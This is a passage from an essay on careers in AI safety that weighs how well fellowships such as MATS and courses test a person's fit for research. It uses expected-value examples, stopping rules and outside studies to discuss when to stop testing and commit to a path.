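MATS concludes that an application can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork. So someone who narrowly misses a place should hardly change her mind about research.

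MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the number of AI safety courses, programmes and organisations applicants had been involved with did not improve predictions of who would make a mentor's ranking. References from AI safety organisations were more informative than other references. Someone who has done two courses would probably improve her chances more by finding a supervisor who will vouch for her than by taking a third.

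### What the alumni figures leave out

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Seventy-two (46%) replied, and 78% of those were doing alignment work. That figure includes the 29% who were researching independently and may or may not have been paid.

Alumni who have left the field have less reason to reply. The true share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS later reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety or security, and it now reports 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The share may have fallen only because recent graduates have had less time to find a job.

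The later success of MATS fellows is at least partly a selection effect, meaning it comes from who got in rather than what the programme did for them. Even a perfect count therefore wouldn't show what MATS caused. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and many of the people it accepts were already heading for the field. Half of the fellows in MATS's survey said they might have done independent research in summer 2023 without the programme, and 46% said they might have studied on their own.

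In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked 63 people who went on the waiting list instead of getting an offer. MATS could follow those who never got a place as a comparison group. If they were working in AI safety two years later at nearly the same rate as participants, the programme would deserve little credit for its placement rate.

For now, the main evidence on causes is alumni's own accounts. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni who volunteered to answer, 32 credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. So they mentioned credentials about as often as skills, perhaps more. People who choose to answer such surveys tend to be those for whom things went well.

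Placement rates are an even worse measure of how well MATS tests fit, because a good test shows some people that they don't belong in the field. One respondent to the 2024 survey came out of MATS feeling out of place in the AI safety community, and wondered whether it was better to have realised this. If that person then left the field, their departure would lower the placement rate, even though finding out would have been well worth a few months.

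To judge her fit, a fellow should ask her mentor for a written assessment of her speed, communication, independence and research taste (her sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing). Employers interviewed by MATS wanted this kind of assessment because they trust a reference from a researcher they know more than credentials or job interviews.

### Programmes built for researchers

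In 2025 a critic of the field's training programmes, who had spent six months applying to fellowships without success, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism had put leadership, policy expertise and media engagement among the skills most worth recruiting. The critic thought that someone who just missed a research fellowship could easily be outstanding in government or advocacy, but would conclude that AI safety had no use for them.

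Someone who does a lot of hiring disagreed with part of this. They would choose a researcher from MATS over a manager with an MBA, because they could teach a technical person to manage people but couldn't give the manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. That is a fair point about managing research teams, but it applies much less to press officers or legislators' advisers, and a research test still isn't good evidence of who would do those jobs well.

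MATS has since added a track for founders, who set up new organisations, and field-builders, who bring people into the field (*Autumn 2026*). The summer round already had a policy and strategy track, but it was harder to get into than the empirical track, with 17 offers for 445 applicants compared with 107 for 1,683.

But a policy fellowship can still mostly test fit for research. Employers told MATS that governance work is largely explaining technical matters to non-experts, and that the people who succeed can work with opponents, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating procedures. Writing a paper on AI regulation tests hardly any of that. The interviews support placing people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks over having them do policy projects in isolation, and the history graduate would learn more about her fit in one of those placements.

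Even among research jobs, a rejection is quite specific to the type of research. MATS's analysis found that mentors in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, cared a lot about mathematics, while those in AI control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and soft skills.

### Short projects when AI writes the code

A finished coding project used to show at least that its author could code. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells participants to let AI do all the coding, because 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research. BlueDot says they should practise research taste instead. Hackathon organisers have also accommodated AI coding tools. AI Safety México, for example, held a three-hour rehearsal for its hackathon with support from Cursor, which makes one.

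This seems right about learning. A project done this way is a poor test of engineering, but it can still show whether she picks a question that a few experiments could answer, notices when a result looks too good to be true, and explains what she found.

To check that she understands the code, BlueDot suggests asking the model that wrote it for a summary, then questioning the model until she is confident that the code does what she intended. This check is weak if the model has misunderstood the experiment, because she may become confident in its mistake. According to MATS's interviews, experienced engineers recognise badly designed AI code and correct it, while juniors often accept it. To find out which group she is in, she could have an agent hide a few errors in a working experiment and see how many she finds.

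AI misuse can also undermine tests of research taste. MATS bans language models from its applications unless a test explicitly allows them. In summer 2026, 393 applicants took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that reviewers flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4.

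Someone testing herself can accidentally get a similarly inflated result if she asks the model what to try next and then counts its good suggestion as her own. Before consulting it, she could write down which experiment she would run and what she expects to find. At the end, she could have an agent do the whole project alone, starting from the original question. If a researcher who doesn't know which report is which judges hers no better than the agent's, the project mostly tested the agent.

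## When to stop testing and commit

Someone could finish a BlueDot course, a hackathon and a SPAR project and still be unsure about research, and there would always be another programme. Whether she should try it depends on what the result could change and how many working years she would have left to benefit from it.

### What a test is worth

A test's information value is how much its result is expected to improve a decision. If someone would choose the same job whatever the result, the test has no information value, however much they enjoy it.

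80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* gives three conditions for a path worth trying: it might be a lot better than someone's current best guess, they are uncertain whether it is, and trying it would reduce that uncertainty fairly easily. Undecided people are often tempted by a job in consulting or accounting, which usually fails the second condition because they are already fairly sure that it isn't their best long-term path.

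Suppose the engineer's job at the bank produces 1 unit a year of whatever she values. Research would produce 2 units a year if she is a good fit and 0.5 if she isn't, and she puts the chance of a good fit at 20%. On average, research would produce 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 units a year, so without more information she should stay at the bank.

Now she can take a month-long test that 70% of good fits and 30% of poor fits pass. Her chance of passing is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%. If she passes, the chance that she is a good fit rises to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%. Research is then worth about 1.05 units a year, so she would switch and gain 0.05 units a year. Since she has only a 38% chance of passing, the test is worth about 0.02 units a year.

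Over ten years that comes to 0.2 units, or 2.4 months of her current output, which is more than the month the test takes. Over three years it is only about 0.7 months, so she would lose by taking the test. She breaks even at a little over four years.

A perfect test would be worth 0.2 units a year, or two years of output over the ten years, so the month-long test provides only a tenth of what she could gain by knowing her fit. If someone who fit research well produced only 1.2 units, even a pass wouldn't make her switch, and the month-long test would be worth nothing.

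This calculation assumes that she takes only one test. Suppose she takes a second, independent and equally accurate test if she passes the first, and moves to research only if she passes both. This plan is worth 0.2 × 0.7² × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3² × 0.5 = 0.062 units a year, or 2.2 months over three years. Testing takes 1.4 months on average, because she usually fails the first test and doesn't take the second. So testing can be worthwhile even over three years if she confirms a pass with a second test.

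After a failure, one more test of the same quality can't change her choice. A pass would only bring her back to 20%, so she would need two in a row. Real tests are also less independent than these. For example, someone who freezes under weekend deadlines will do badly at two hackathons for the same reason.

### Rules for stopping

Few people can reliably quantify their own prospects, so advisers offer stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for when to stop testing and commit to an option.

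The ladder ends when the best guess stops changing or the time budget runs out. 80,000 Hours' *How much should you research your career?* tells people to aim for a stable guess rather than a confident one. Its author had wondered for years whether to focus on writing, building an organisation or something else, had rarely felt more than 60% sure of any option, and eventually chose writing for a while. A time budget will sometimes cut off a useful test because it ignores what the person is learning, but it is easy to follow and ends testing even for someone whose guess never settles.

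In *How much career exploration is enough?*, the productivity coach Lynette Bye suggests that a person write down each week how likely they are to end up in each option, as percentages that add up to 100. Once the percentages haven't changed for several weeks, and the person doesn't expect news soon, they commit and review the decision about once a year. One weakness is that the percentages will also stay the same if the person has done nothing to test their options for a month. They could fix this by also noting what they did each week.

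Lewis (2023), in *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, asks how much a person's confidence is likely to change. He calls a belief resilient if he doesn't expect it to move much. He might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 50%, the same as heads on a coin toss, but a forecast could easily change his mind about the rain.

His example is someone who is 60% confident that she should go to medical school. If she expects a year of reflection to move that figure by about 20 percentage points, she has roughly a 30% chance of deciding not to go, and the year may be worth taking. Suppose she takes it and comes out 58% confident, but now expects another year to move that figure by only 5 points. She still has a 42% chance of being wrong, but only about a 6% chance of changing her mind, so she should apply.

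I would not expect anyone to forecast her own confidence that precisely.

Lewis suggests she look instead at how much her research has changed her view so far. If talking to one employee changed her view of a job a lot, she should talk to a couple more. If her notes have grown from 10 pages to 30 without changing her view, another 20 pages probably won't change it either.

His rule is better than waiting for a stable guess because it distinguishes between kinds of test. An engineer whose ranking hasn't changed after 30 hours of reading has learned that more reading is pointless, but three weeks of fixing a bug could still change the ranking. The rule also helps someone who is 70% confident in the morning and 40% in the evening. If she relied on Bye's record, she would never commit. Lewis would have her decide once the swings have stopped getting smaller, because next month's guess is unlikely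 to be better than today's.

The mid-career job changer who burnt out on applications used a cruder limit, which was to change direction or give up after about 100 hours without any signal or progress. They thought the right number could be much higher or lower for other people, depending on their savings, free time and the job market. They found a job after about 100 hours, so the figure may mostly describe their own search. It is also a rule for ending a job hunt, which can fail for reasons other than poor fit.

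These rules don't work well with tests that nobody can fail. In 80,000 Hours' *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*, Lawsen, a careers adviser, describes would-be writers who draft a lot, publish almost nothing, and after two years still don't know how good they are. He prefers something like a ten-hour report on part of a field, written over a weekend and sent to people who can say whether it is nonsense.

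After deciding, Lawsen commits for a fixed period, such as a couple of years, and by default doesn't consider other jobs until it ends. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had worked for six or seven years without staying in any job longer than 12 months. Lewis similarly advises people to try something for a set number of months and judge it afterwards, rather than agonise throughout.

He also points out that trying an option can teach more than thinking about it further. Suppose the engineer could spend a year in the research job, learn her fit for certain, and return to the bank if it was poor. On average, she would lose 0.2 units in the first year and gain 0.2 in each of the next nine, for a net gain of 1.6 units. That is far more than the month-long test is worth, but she can only try the job if she gets an offer.

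### The 37% rule

A well-known mathematical answer comes from the secretary problem. An employer interviews candidates in random order, can compare each one only with those already seen, and must hire or reject each on the spot. To maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject the first 37% and then hire the next one who is better than everyone seen so far. In a 40-year career, that would mean exploring for almost 15 years.

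Most of the standard problem's assumptions don't hold for careers. In that problem, exploring has no downside and second best counts as failure, whereas most people would be happy with a very good job. The employer also initially knows nothing about the candidates, while a person choosing a career already knows quite a lot about her options. 80,000 Hours thinks these differences shorten the ideal search. Being able to return to a rejected option, which the standard problem forbids, lengthens it, but 80,000 Hours doubts that this is enough to cancel out the other differences.

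80,000 Hours suggests making exploration a top priority for 5–20% of a career, or 2–8 years. This range is a judgement rather than a calculated result. It includes time spent in jobs and degrees, so it doesn't justify spending eight years on short tests such as hackathons.

Its usual first recommendation, which could end the search much sooner, is that a person rank paths by how much good she would do if they went unusually well, try one of the best, and stay if she is on track. She needs a backup plan and should watch for careers that are hard to re-enter. Someone who leaves academia after a PhD may not get back in, so when two options are close, it can make sense to start with the one that is easier to reverse.

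### Levitt's coin tosses

Some people run out of useful tests and are still torn. In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt studied people who were struggling with a decision. They described it on a website, which tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and tails meant leaving things alone for at least two months. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job, and surveyed participants two and six months later.

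On important decisions, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails. Since the coin was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. Levitt divided the difference in their later happiness by the difference in the share who had made a change, which estimates the effect of the change on people whom the coin swayed. At six months, the estimated gain in happiness was 2.15 points on a 10-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. At two months it was 0.55, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

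Dividing by such a small number makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. The heads group as a whole was only about a quarter of a point happier than the tails group at six months, so a modest bias in who answered could change the estimate a lot. Levitt received 13,935 surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, partly because the experiment ended before some of the later ones were due. The estimated gain from quitting a job was 5.2 points (standard error 2.3), which is hard to believe. The estimated gain from going back to school was about zero.

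The participants were also unusual. They were mostly young, male, educated followers of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and they were willing to let a coin toss influence their lives.

80,000 Hours cites the experiment when it advises people who are on the fence about quitting to quit, though it would expect a smaller effect if someone repeated the study. The experiment seems to support that advice as far as happiness goes. But Levitt didn't measure how well people performed in their new jobs or compare deciding now with doing one more test. The engineer therefore has some reason to leave the bank if she is truly undecided, but she can't learn from the experiment whether she would be any good at research.

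### The case against endless exploration

The argument that people in AI safety explore for too long has four premises:

1. Later tests rarely change the choice.
2. Each programme prepares people mainly for the next one.
3. Jobs are so scarce that capable people keep cycling through applications and programmes.
4. Delay costs more if the chance to influence AI is time-limited.

The critics below each support only part of this argument.

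Lewis comes closest to saying that later tests rarely change the choice. His impression from giving advice is that most people deliberate too little about big decisions, but that people in effective altruism tend to deliberate too much. He doesn't count how often a fifth or sixth test changed anyone's mind. A later test can also be more useful than an earlier one. After the engineer passes her first test, the second is worth more than five times as much as the first was, because it can catch a false pass. A tenth conversation with the same sort of researcher is much less likely to help.

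Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best data on how many people do more than one fellowship. Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 72 of them (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards, which he thought didn't seem very efficient. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship.

Clay's figures suggest that most fellowships don't mainly prepare people for other fellowships, and he didn't claim that they do. The figures probably understate how often people do more than one, though, because he relied on what people posted on LinkedIn and included some who were still in a programme. His rough estimate that 80% of alumni now work in AI safety also counts against the idea that fellowships mainly lead to more fellowships. A grantmaker replied that two fellowships may be fine, since some people need three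 months to change careers and others need six. People can build skills in training even when they learn nothing new about their fit.

The scarcity of jobs is easier to document. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) was written by someone who spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. It reports that the number of applicants is rising at a "preposterous rate" and that beginners can hardly get entry-level positions. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of 20 programmes would have a 54% chance of being rejected by all of them.

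The same review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that just over a thousand people were working full time on reducing AI risks in 2025. The field would have to grow very fast to employ all the fellows, though some will do two fellowships and others will return to their studies or old jobs. The total number of job openings would be more informative, but there doesn't seem to be a figure for it.

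In interviews published in 2026, one organisation reported 670 applications for a special-projects position. Other employers had trouble filling jobs outside research despite hundreds of applicants, because few combined general competence with knowledge of the field. So some capable people probably can't find work in AI safety, while some vacancies stay open. Neither fact is evidence that a particular rejected applicant is a poor fit.

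### Short timelines

80,000 Hours accepts that delay is worse for people trying to shape a fast-moving technology, because it becomes harder to influence over time. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* goes further and advises people to stop waiting for approval if they expect powerful AI soon, keep getting rejected, can motivate themselves and have enough savings. It recommends that they choose a risk, find out who is already working on it, and offer those people specific help.

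This could be a good test as well as useful work, since the person receiving the help can see how well she does it. Commenters pointed out that people with children or debts may not be able to work unpaid, and that a newcomer to political advocacy could do harm. Several suggested starting in the evenings, and one thought most people could find four to eight hours a week.

Short timelines are a stronger reason to shorten tests than to skip them. The engineer's month-long test needs a horizon of just over four years to be worthwhile, but a one-week test of the same accuracy would need only about one. If she gives equal odds to having three useful years and ten, her average horizon is 6.5 years and the month-long test is worth about 1.6 months, more than the month it takes, so she can take it without first settling the argument about AI timelines. A multi-year trial such as Karnofsky's research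 milestones is much harder to justify if three years is likely. Even 80,000 Hours' 5–20% would allow only two to seven months of exploration over a three-year horizon.

Committing early can also be a mistake. Someone who rushes into research and is half as productive as she was at the bank loses more with every year she stays. But she can usually leave. Lewis saw several people from his medical school leave medicine, some after years of training, and it was almost never a disaster.

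### Exploring, upskilling and waiting

People often describe all the time before their first job in AI safety as exploring. Some of that time is spent upskilling, which means studying or training to become employable in the field, and some is spent waiting for a vacancy.

| Activity | What she doesn't have yet | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | A settled ranking of her options | No affordable test is likely to change the ranking |
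| Upskilling | A skill that the job requires | She can do a named task to the standard an employer wants |
| Waiting | An offer | She gets one, or reaches a date or savings limit she set beforehand |

Someone who has settled on research but keeps getting rejected may take another course and call it exploring. It is exploring only if some result could change how she ranks her career options. If none could, the course is upskilling if she lacks something it teaches, which she can check by asking someone who hires for the job. Otherwise she is waiting, which she could do more cheaply by keeping her current job and helping with a project at weekends.

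How much upskilling an experienced person needs is disputed. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that mid-career professionals in communications, operations or management may need only a week of reading and a weekend workshop. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that people who recruit and train others for the field need tacit knowledge that reading groups can't provide. Both could be right about different jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also suggests that organisations can often hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, so an accountant has little reason to spend a year on AI safety courses before applying.

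A deadline matters most while waiting for an offer, because a good candidate can do everything right and still not be hired. Of 18 experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 while trying to enter the field, seven had reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. For anyone who has given up a salary, the deadline should fall well before the money runs out. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advised having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year.
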